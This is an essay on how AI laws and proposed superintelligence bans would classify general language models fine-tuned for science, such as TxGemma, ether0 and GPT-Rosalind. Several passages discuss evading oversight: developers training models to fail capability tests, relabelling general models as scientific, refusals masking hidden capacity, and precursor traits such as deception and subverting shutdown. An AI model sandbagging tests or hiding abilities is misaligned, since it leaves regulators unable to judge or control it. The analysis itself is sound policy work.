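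If F, B and C are the scores of the fine-tuned model, the base and the control after the same retraining, then

share recovered = (F − C) / (B − C)

Suppose the base scores 52%, the control 27% and Predict 47%. Predict would then cover 20 of the 25 points between the control and the base, a share of 80%, and most of the general knowledge it seemed to have lost would have been there all along. If Predict instead improved no faster than the control, that knowledge would probably be gone, or at least out of reach of this method. A better method might still find more, so the test sets a minimum for what a model can still do. It would be sensible to repeat the test with different data before calling any model narrow in this sense.

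Anyone with a few suitable chips could run this test on TxGemma, ether0 or C2S-Scale, because the weights of these models and their base models are public. Only OpenAI, or an outside evaluator it allowed to fine-tune the model, could run the test on GPT-Rosalind.

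## How laws in force classify a fine-tuned model

The main laws that classify AI models do not require testing for recoverable ability. The European Union's rules, which are the most detailed, start by classifying a model by the amount of computation used to train it and the kind of output it produces. California also uses training computation as a criterion, but regulates only models trained with far more of it than TxGemma was. New York has a similar law that takes effect in January 2027.

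### The European definition

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Other developers must be able to build the model into a variety of products. The definition leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

A company that places such a model on the EU market is its provider. Offering the weights as a free download can count as placing the model on the market. Providers must document the model for regulators and for businesses that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement unless the licence allows only research use, so a developer that limits a model to research can end up with more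 duties.

The Act gives no test for "significant generality". The European Commission, which enforces this part of the law, proposed one in July 2025. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

- its training took more than 10²³ FLOP, and
- it can generate language (text or speech), or turn text into images or video.

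The Commission based the first number on eight widely used models with around 1 billion parameters, whose training took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP by its estimates. It had first proposed 10²², according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* (2025). It raised the figure after deciding that some of its original example models, which non-commercial groups had built purely for research, were unrepresentative. The Commission set the second condition because, in its view, language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, a wider range of abilities than any other kind of output allows. AlphaFold does not meet this condition because it produces protein structures.

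A model that meets both conditions can still be too specialised to count. The Commission gives eight examples of specialised models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold. One transcribes speech into text, so it meets both conditions, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. Models that play chess or predict the weather already fail the output condition. Conversely, a model below the threshold counts if it is unusually versatile. In all eight examples, the developer trained the model specifically for its task, and the Commission does not describe any of them as starting out as a general language model. The examples are therefore more useful for classifying AlphaFold than TxGemma.

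The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Models on the market before August 2025, such as TxGemma, have until August 2027 to comply.

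The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the definition of a general-purpose model, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The amendment was the Act's first substantive one and postponed the rules for many high-risk uses of AI, such as in employment and education, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

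### Who carries the duties

The Commission treats fine-tuning differently depending on who does it. If the original provider trains its own model further, the Commission considers the result the same model. It holds that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pretraining run and may later include "fine-tuning for specialisation". Google made both Gemma 2 and TxGemma, and OpenAI made both GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5. On this reading, neither company created a new model under EU law, and each company's duties for its general model extend to the scientific version.

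A developer who fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the large-scale harm that the most advanced models could cause). The Commission's indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, passing that threshold generally creates a presumption, but whether a change is significant is still assessed case by case. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same extra data takes more compute. Even above the threshold, the new provider has to document only the modification and the data used for it.

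The table gives estimates of these shares for five scientific models, assuming six operations per parameter per token. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and the 13-billion-parameter version of the first LLaMA on 1 trillion. Google trained the smallest Gemma 2 on 2 trillion and the largest on 13 trillion. The one-third rule does not apply to Google's own fine-tuning, so the TxGemma rows assume that another company did the same work.

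| Scientific model | Base model (FLOP) | Fine-tuning (FLOP) | Fine-tuning as share of base | Total above 10²³? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TxGemma-Predict 2B | 3.1 × 10²² | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 3% | No |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 7.8 × 10²² | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 3% | No |
| Meditron 70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | 2.0 × 10²² | 2% | Yes |
| Me-LLaMA 70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | 5.4 × 10²² | 6% | Yes |
| TxGemma 27B | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²² | 0.5% | Yes |

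None of them comes close to a third of the original model's training compute. To reach that with the largest Gemma 2 model, a company would have to fine-tune on about 4.3 trillion tokens, 65 times as many as Google used for TxGemma. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, and calls it "primarily forward-looking". Its *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models without heavy regulation.

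The rule can give odd results when the base model's compute is secret. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate it, the limit becomes a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. For base models classed as posing systemic risk, it is a third of 10²⁵. Me-LLaMA's training exceeds the lower limit, but its developers stay below the usual threshold because Meta published how many tokens it used to train Llama 2. If Meta had kept that number secret and the developers had been unable to estimate the compute, the same training would have exceeded the limit.

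Developers who don't have these duties may have others, because the Act also regulates finished AI systems according to their use. A hospital product built on a medical model can therefore be high-risk no matter who provides the model. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that a system can move into a stricter risk category when someone adapts it to a new use, and that the intended purpose is harder to determine for general-purpose systems.

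### Whether the fine-tuned model is general

The one-third rule only helps decide who has the duties; it doesn't test whether a fine-tuned model is general. If a university had made TxGemma, its fine-tuning would have amounted to half a percent of the base model's compute, so the university would normally not become a provider, and Google would remain the provider of Gemma 2. The university's model could still be as general as Gemma 2, or much less so.

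Whether TxGemma counts as a general-purpose model depends on whether its training compute exceeds the 10²³ threshold, what it outputs and what it can do. The base model's training counts towards the total because it produced most of what is in the weights. Both 27-billion-parameter versions of TxGemma are therefore at about 21 times the threshold, and both generate text, so they are presumed to be general-purpose.

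That seems right for the Chat version, which kept 97% of its base model's margin over guessing on MMLU. Its skill at drug development does not disqualify it. The European Commission explained, in answers that predate the guidelines, that a model fine-tuned to excel at a specific task may still display significant generality.

Predict is harder to classify, because it kept 57% of the margin and has trouble with conversation. Its smallest version is presumed not to be general-purpose because it falls below the compute threshold, although Google trained it on the same kind of data and for the same purpose as the larger versions.

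### A fine-tune that can do little else

ether0 has a better claim to the exception. A model of its size passes 10²³ FLOP after about 700 billion tokens of pretraining, well below what is usual for a modern model with 24 billion parameters. It also writes text, so it is presumably general by the Commission's criterion. But its developers at FutureHouse report that it has lost the ability to chat and follow general instructions. If chemistry problems are all it can do competently, it should fall outside the definition for the same reason as the speech transcriber.

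FutureHouse would have to decide how to show this, because the Commission has not specified a test. In its guidelines, the Commission says only that it may take benchmarks into account in future.

The Act is also unclear on whether hidden abilities count. A model "displays" generality through its observed behaviour, which would favour ether0. But the definition also refers to what the model "is capable of", and a regulator could argue that this includes an ability that returns after brief further training. The guidelines do not address the question. Counting such abilities would make the exception hard to use for any model built on a general one, because outsiders could always suggest another way to bring the ability back.

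If Google's fine-tuning counts only as further development of Gemma 2, it is unclear whether Google could claim the exception for Predict alone while Gemma 2 remains a general-purpose model. The guidelines treat different stages of development as the same model and do not cover the case where one stage is much narrower than the others.

A scientific developer might find it easier to rely on the Act's exclusion for AI models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. A model used only to study molecules in a laboratory could qualify even if it could also do unrelated tasks, such as passing a law exam. The word "sole" makes the exclusion less certain for a model that anyone can download and use for something else. The exclusion would not cover a hospital that used the model to choose treatments for patients.

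The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches the capabilities of the most advanced models and poses systemic risk. Stricter rules then require its provider to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The provider can contest the classification with benchmark results and other evidence, but bears the burden of proof. The Commission will not accept the argument that precautions have made the model safe, because it regards precautions as a way to manage the risk, not a reason to lift the classification.

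OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used to train its biology model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5. If the base model, GPT-5.5, is over the 10²⁵ threshold, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is too. Vetting customers is a precaution, so it would not get the model reclassified. OpenAI also could not easily argue that the model is narrow, because it has described the model's abilities outside biology as comparable to those of GPT-5.5.

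### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a foundation model as one that was trained on broad data, is designed for generality of output, and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

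The threshold is nearly 50 times the training total for the largest TxGemma model, so the law does not cover TxGemma or any of the other open models in the table. It could cover GPT-Rosalind if GPT-5.5 took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, because the biology training adds to that total and the law makes no allowance for specialisation.

OpenAI might argue that a model for biologists is not "designed for generality of output". Unlike the European definition, this phrase refers to the developer's intent, so a narrow purpose could take a model outside the law. The argument would be weak for a model that OpenAI promotes partly for coding and tool use. California also requires developers to publish a report when they release a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model. This requirement may cover a scientific version even if it is not a new frontier model. The report must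 include details such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

California also treats the size of a model separately from who is responsible for it. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to pass the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A small biotechnology company that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it on proteins would not take on a frontier developer's duties, even though the combined compute is above the threshold. European regulators would compare the company's training compute with the base model's, while California compares it with a fixed number, but the outcome is the same for ordinary fine-tuning.

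When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the act used a different definition. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train, as well as some cheaper models made by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. It could therefore have covered a compact scientific model trained on a frontier model's answers. The EU's guidelines do not require developers of distilled models to count the compute used to train the larger model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that bring it close to California's law, so both states should treat a specialised frontier model in much the same way.

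In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was only 10²³ for models trained primarily on biological sequences, such as DNA, because of concern that they might be dangerous at a much smaller scale. The largest TxGemma would have exceeded the lower threshold, but most of its training data was ordinary text, so the biological rule would probably not have applied. A model trained from random weights on DNA could have been covered with a twentieth of TxGemma's compute.

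### Compute as a stand-in for generality

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service, the Act regulates general-purpose models "according to their capabilities". In practice, the Commission starts with compute, which it admits is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Its reason is that compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, which developers can estimate fairly easily, even before training starts. It also considers it unworkable to list every task a general-purpose model must perform, and it wants a check that small developers can carry out. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure.

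These advantages are greatest for a model trained from random weights on varied text, where more compute usually means more general ability. Fine-tuning weakens that connection, as the difference between Predict and Chat shows. The one-third rule is similarly weak at tracking risk. Training on ten examples stopped Llama 2 from refusing harmful requests and took negligible compute, so a similar change to a more dangerous model would fall far below the threshold. Merged models are also difficult to classify by compute, because merging takes no training. The Commission partly addresses this by counting the compute used for both original models when it decides whether the merged model poses systemic risk.

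Researchers have proposed measuring generality more directly. Before the EU settled on compute, Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) examined four approaches, based on how many distinct tasks a system can do, how well it does them, how well it adapts to new ones, and whether new abilities emerge. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has since published a series of studies by outside researchers. According to the European Commission (2025), these studies informed the guidelines but do not necessarily represent its position.

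*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to decide whether a model is general. The conference version, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, describes testing models in four areas: attention, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. The method takes account of how demanding each question is and combines the scores into a single measure of generality. Unlike a count of FLOP, such a measure could show that Chat is still general, and it might classify Predict or ether0 as not general.

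Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, suggest two ways to judge how much modification has changed a model's behaviour. Regulators could compare the abilities or individual answers of the original and modified versions, or use indirect signs such as the amount of fine-tuning compute and data. Comparing individual answers would also show whether Predict's lower exam score comes from a bias towards A and B.

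Direct tests take more work than multiplying three numbers, and developers could train a model to do badly on them to escape regulation. They also mostly measure a model in its current state. Of the four approaches that Uuk and colleagues examined, adaptability comes closest to testing recoverable ability.

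## How proposed bans on superintelligence would treat these models

Current laws let companies build very capable general models if they meet certain requirements. Three recent proposals would ban the most capable ones. An American bill defines the banned systems mainly by comparing them with people, a British bill by whether they could defeat the authorities, and a draft international agreement by the compute used in training. How each proposal would treat a scientific model built on a general one depends largely on its definition. None is likely to take effect soon.

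### The American definition

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily pause other advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

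*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar published before the bill itself, defined superintelligence as an AI system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed those of people across a broad range of tasks. The introduced bill seems to set a higher bar. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks, or be able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Stan doesn't mention easy modification, so it is unclear whether the bill kept that phrase. Any ban based on ability will still have to deal with systems that lack the banned abilities but can easily be modified to have them.

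Suppose a general model meets the definition of superintelligence, and its developer fine-tunes it on drug-discovery questions until it answers everything with a single letter. When tested as it stands, the model no longer beats people at most tasks. If the ban covers only what a system exhibits, the developer can keep and sell it. If the ban also covers what a system can easily be modified to exhibit, the model is still illegal whenever a short round of retraining would bring back its old abilities, as it often did in the experiments on restoring them.

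A ban on superintelligence would not make TxGemma illegal. Retraining TxGemma-Predict could at best return it to the level of its base model, Gemma 2, which is far from superintelligent. Under a ban based on ability, a scientific model's narrowness matters only if its base model is at or near the forbidden level. This makes narrowness far more relevant for GPT-Rosalind than for ether0 or C2S-Scale.

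"Easily" would need a definition. The American assault weapons ban of 1994 used similar wording. It covered magazines that held more than ten rounds, and also those that someone could have "readily restored or converted" to hold that many. An expert can examine a magazine and show how to convert it, but only a successful restoration would settle whether a language model could easily be restored.

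How easy a model is to modify also depends on who is modifying it. OpenAI could fine-tune GPT-Rosalind in an afternoon, while its customers can't change the weights. Some modifications need no training. Agentic-Tx, for example, gained general abilities from software that connected TxGemma to Gemini and a search engine.

How to compare these models with people is just as unsettled. On MMLU, TxGemma's Chat version beats untrained people but not experts. A regulator would have to decide which people to compare a model with, on which tasks and under what conditions. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, calls the proposal naive about how complicated such benchmarking is.

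### One trait is enough

The bill also forbids systems well short of superintelligence. Del Schlangen, writing in Reason, a libertarian magazine, says it lists six "precursor" characteristics, defined as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of them. They include the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports three others: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

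A narrow model can have one of these traits. The bill would ban a program that could only design nerve agents, just as it would ban a general model that could design them, so proving that a scientific model has no other abilities would be no defence. This part of the bill probably matters more to drug discovery than the definition of superintelligence, because much of the knowledge needed to make a safe drug also helps to make a poison.

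GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is an obvious candidate for the weapons trait, since OpenAI rates its biological and chemical ability as High. A less obvious candidate is ether0, which FutureHouse trained to refuse requests for chemical weapons, presumably because it thought the model might otherwise help. A model that refuses doesn't show the trait in ordinary use, but Roll Call describes the trait as a "capacity", and refusals can superficially mask a capacity, as they did in Llama 2.

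The ban on possession would matter most for models with downloadable weights. Anyone who has a copy of ether0 possesses it, including a university that downloaded it in 2025 and has since forgotten about it. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison, and Schlangen points out that the penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A laboratory that never checked what its chemistry model could do might count as reckless. GPT-Rosalind's customers have less to worry about regarding possession because the weights stay with OpenAI, although deploying the model could still be an offence.

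A developer might try to comply by training the dangerous ability out of the model. The new department would supervise such removals, according to a press release from the Office of Sen. Sanders. The summary lists unauthorised cyberattacks and the subversion of shutdown commands as examples of abilities to remove. But evidence on unlearning shows that knowledge removed after training often comes back. If the law also covered what a model can easily be modified to do, a model whose dangerous ability could easily be restored would still be illegal.

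### Casar's assurance and the critics' reply

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs", Roll Call reports. The sponsors' summary contains no exemption for science or medicine, so his assurance depends on medical models falling outside the bill's general definitions.

The pause would not cover most of these models because, according to Stan, it applies to systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. The largest TxGemma model was trained with about a fifth of that, and the largest Me-LLaMA model with less than a tenth. OpenAI hasn't published the figure for GPT-Rosalind, but it may well be above the threshold. If so, OpenAI could not develop new versions until the department had enough staff and had set its rules. After that, the company would need a charter from the department, and would have to submit its plans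 before development and get approval before release.

The precursor traits are a bigger problem for Casar's assurance. Schlangen's article in Reason quotes the sponsors' press release, which describes today's models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are listed traits. Schlangen argues that, by that description, the bill would outlaw models the leading companies already have. A biology model made from one of them would also be illegal unless the biology training had removed those traits, and companies could not lawfully keep the base model to make another.

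Supporters could answer that a press release is not a legal test. Regulators would have to decide whether a model automates research or greatly accelerates it, which is a matter of degree. Schlangen accepts that "greatly" is debatable. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI's contribution to research and development. It is unclear whether a doubling would count as "greatly".

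Casar has since talked about a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. Such a ban would restrict science less. OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-5.5 below High for self-improvement, so the ban might allow a biology model of its generation but prohibit a later one built from a stronger base model.

### The British bill

In 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the UK Parliament as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law. ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, drafted it. The bill targets AI systems that can seriously damage national security through their ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities", a definition quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent'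 AI*. It would create criminal offences punishable by large fines or prison, and provide for monitoring and restricting the precursors of such systems.

This definition applies regardless of how a system compares with people, how many fields it is good in, or whether its purpose is scientific. TxGemma's Chat version can pass an exam in law and history, but it would be legal because it could not overpower a government.

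The quoted British definition would probably miss a model that helped someone design a virus, because the damage to British security, though possibly enormous, would come from the virus and not from any ability to subvert the authorities. The weapons trait in the American bill would cover such a model. The British definition could, however, cover a biology model whose base model is expert at breaking into computers. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could reach its Critical level in cybersecurity, so a scientific version of that model might come closer to meeting the British definition because of its programming ability than because of its ability in biology.

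Sobel told Parliament that AI promises "vast benefits for science, medicine and the UK's prosperity", but that superintelligence is different because it would be "an entity in its own right", not a tool. Sobel had in mind self-improvement, self-replication and resistance to being shut down. As far as anyone knows, a fine-tuned chemistry model has none of these features. But whether a model is a tool or an entity depends partly on the software around it. With different software, the same weights can label cells one at a time or plan weeks of work.

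### An agreement based on compute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, published a more detailed plan in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

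The agreement prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval, and inspectors monitor them. Smaller runs are unrestricted. Scher and colleagues set these thresholds low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. The ban covers new training, and they want existing AI to stay in use.

How a proposed ban would treat a scientific model depends on what counts as one training run. The coalition could count fine-tuning on its own or add it to all the base model's previous training. The table applies both methods to estimates from earlier comparisons of base models and their scientific versions.

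| Scientific model | Fine-tuning alone (FLOP) | Result | Base plus fine-tuning (FLOP) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TxGemma-Predict 2B | 1.0 × 10²¹ | Free | 3.2 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 2.1 × 10²¹ | Free | 8.0 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| TxGemma 27B | 1.1 × 10²² | Needs approval | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Meditron 70B | 2.0 × 10²² | Needs approval | 8.6 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
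| Me-LLaMA 70B | 5.4 × 10²² | Needs approval | 8.9 × 10²³ | Needs approval |

The first method fits the plan better, because it leaves people free to adapt the models they already have. Under it, Google could make TxGemma again from the existing Gemma 2, with approval, but could not train a new Gemma 2, which took about twice the maximum permitted compute. TxGemma's fine-tuning is barely above the monitoring threshold, so the way its operations are counted could determine whether it needs approval. If LoRA saved a quarter of them, the total would fall to 0.8 × 10²² FLOP and no approval would be needed.

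Under the second method, nobody could legally fine-tune Gemma 2 27B, because its training compute is already over the limit and even ten examples would add to it. Nor could anyone fine-tune two strong open models that Scher and colleagues mention, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). The method would rule out much scientific AI in order to prevent very small changes to existing models.

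Counting only fine-tuning compute has the opposite weakness. A developer could add up to 10²⁴ FLOP to an existing model in one approved run, nearly half of what Google used to pretrain Gemma 2. That is enough to make a general model noticeably better, whatever the developer calls it. As a safeguard, inspectors would check that training at this scale uses only approved methods and no new algorithms. Scher and colleagues write that a future innovation that makes much better use of fine-tuning compute would be a major risk to the agreement.

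The plan also restricts AI research to prevent more capable general models while allowing "safe and beneficial narrow AI models". The coalition would write explicit exceptions for safe, application-specific work, such as self-driving cars. A drug-discovery model like TxGemma also seems application-specific, but it is built on a general language model, which a driving system need not contain. The self-driving example, like the EU's, therefore does little to show how TxGemma would be treated.

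### What monitoring would miss

The agreement would not allow more than 16 H100 AI chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, running at 40% of their top speed, could repeat TxGemma's fine-tuning in about three weeks. They could restore a model's general ability much faster, if it is recoverable. Retraining the largest TxGemma on 300 million tokens would take around two hours on the same chips. It would use about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is one two-hundredth of the monitoring threshold, and nobody would have to report it.

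This gap does little harm as long as people are allowed to use the base model anyway. Restoring Predict's general ability produces something like Gemma 2, which anyone can download, so there would be no reason to disguise Gemma 2 as a drug-discovery model to get it past inspectors.

Regulators can tolerate scientific versions of weak or freely available models, but it would be a mistake to extend that tolerance to versions of a base model that is illegal or kept secret by its owner. Such a version might be the only legal copy of those weights, and two hours of retraining could turn it back into something close to the base model.

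### The cost to science

An exemption for finished scientific models would offer limited protection, because these models are built on general-purpose models that must be trained first. Under the MIRI agreement, researchers could keep fine-tuning existing general-purpose models for decades but would never get a much better one to start from.

If a ban stopped general-purpose models from improving, some scientific fields would lose more than others. Medicine might lose the most. Language models have become better at medicine largely because general-purpose models have improved overall, and medical fine-tuning added little to the Llama models' performance on exam questions. More medical fine-tuning probably wouldn't make up for the lost progress.

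Under a ban, chemistry models would have more room to improve, because fine-tuning has helped more in chemistry and the choice of data has mattered more than the choice of base model. Chemists could keep improving their data for a long time while using existing base models. Specialist models such as AlphaFold don't need a general-purpose base model, so only the compute limits, and perhaps the rules on new algorithms, would affect them.

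Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities", but think this is justified because even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. Marcus agrees that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but objects to a permanent ban that only Congress could undo. He also thinks the American proposal gives too much attention to hypothetical future risks and too little to current ones. Someone who believes the risk is small or far off will see a delayed cancer drug as the more certain harm. Measurements of TxGemma can't resolve this disagreement, which is about how dangerous superintelligence would be.

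### Whether a scientific purpose should be enough

Casar, Sobel, and Scher et al. all want useful scientific AI to continue. They mostly speak of tools, medical breakthroughs or narrow systems, rather than general models fine-tuned for science. It is unclear whether their assurances cover GPT-Rosalind, and they would probably not all agree.

The simplest argument for exempting these models is that they have a legitimate purpose. There is no obvious reason for a law that stops a company from building a machine able to overthrow governments to also stop pharmacologists from predicting toxicity. Lawyers can also work with purpose, because it appears in licences, contracts and marketing. The European Union already excludes models made solely for scientific research. But as with the medical models' licences, a model's purpose can change while its weights stay the same. The owner's good intentions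 also offer little protection if superintelligence is dangerous because it might act against everyone's wishes, as Scher and colleagues fear.

Supporters of an exemption can also point out how little compute fine-tuning uses. TxGemma's fine-tuning took half a percent of the compute used to train its base model, Gemma 2, and no plausible amount of such training would turn Gemma 2 into a superintelligence. This is a good reason not to restrict the fine-tuning itself, but a bad reason to exempt the finished model, because nearly all of its capabilities come from the base model's training.

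A third argument is that some scientific models do very badly outside their field. ether0, for example, can't hold a conversation, so it is hard to see how it could deceive a government. Opponents can reply that the ability to converse may only be hidden, and easy to restore. But retraining ether0 briefly might give back a chat model like Mistral-Small from early 2025, which was not considered dangerous. The reply is therefore strong only when the base model was already dangerous.

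The weapons trait matters regardless of these arguments. A model that could design a pathogen would be unsafe even if it had a narrow purpose, a small training run and no ability to discuss history. Its specialisation would be the source of the danger, so a blanket exemption for science would exempt systems that a ban should cover.

### Relabelling

An exemption would also give companies a very strong reason to call general models scientific, because they could otherwise face what the American bill's sponsors call a "corporate death penalty".

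The TxGemma experiments show that a general-purpose model might need little change to be presented as a scientific one. A company could fine-tune its flagship model on a data mixture like TxGemma-Chat's. If the result resembled TxGemma-Chat, the model would become much better at predicting drug properties and lose almost none of its general knowledge. The company could then release it as a pharmacology model and cite benchmark results showing that it had learned some pharmacology, without saying anything false. The title of OpenAI's protein preprint already comes close to describing GPT-6 this way.

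Inspectors could not detect relabelling just by finding general data in the training mixture, because honest developers also include such data for replay. Forbidding replay would make relabelling harder, but it would also make medical models worse.

Companies could evade stricter tests in another way. If the exemption required low scores outside the field, a company could train its model on millions of two-way questions, as Google did with Predict for reasons unrelated to evasion, and cite the drop in exam results as evidence that the model qualifies. A buyer could later undo the change. Marcus makes a related complaint about the ban as a whole, that it would leave room for authoritarians "to play games with the rules". A government could, for example, disguise a secret superintelligence project as a national programme for cancer research.

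An exemption for fine-tuning alone would be much less open to abuse than one for whole models. A rule could let anyone adapt a legal base model to science but ban any new base model above the limit, whatever its stated purpose. Developers would then have no reason to relabel an illegal base model as scientific. The MIRI agreement would have roughly this effect if each training run counts separately.

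### Testing before exempting

A regulator could decide case by case instead of exempting all of these models or none. Marcus recommends wording from Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Aguirre would let developers continue with narrowly scoped tools and build systems "significantly below the current frontier in software development, cyber, and autonomous capabilities". Anything with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy would have to wait until its developer had shown an independent authority, with high assurance, that people could control it. Marcus prefers this to a permanent ban because it gives companies a standard to meet.

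TxGemma and ether0 would pass the second condition whether or not they count as narrow. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is harder to classify. It was close to the frontier in June 2026, but OpenAI has released stronger general models since. If "current" means at the time of assessment, the same weights could go from too capable to acceptable within months. A pause would prevent this by keeping the frontier fixed.

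Aguirre's three abilities (programming, hacking and working alone for long periods) are more useful than MMLU for this purpose because they are much closer to what people fear. Knowledge of contract law, which MMLU tests, does not make a model dangerous. The developers of TxGemma, ether0 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 have published few scores for the three abilities, so a regulator deciding case by case would first have to request them.

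For open models, a university could afford to run those tests, and an agency could skip them for any model whose base had already passed. Models with a strong base but poor scores outside their field would be harder to judge. For these, the agency would also need to try restoring the lost abilities and test for dangerous knowledge within the field.

Supporters of a blanket exemption could reasonably object that case-by-case testing would cause delays. A small laboratory might wait months for permission to use a model that turns out to be harmless. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, argue that researchers cannot reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, and that governments have to stop training before a dangerous system exists. Testing a finished scientific model comes too late to do this, because its base model is already running. Case-by-case testing would therefore work best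 as an addition to limits on new base models, with the agency focusing on the few scientific models whose bases are near those limits.
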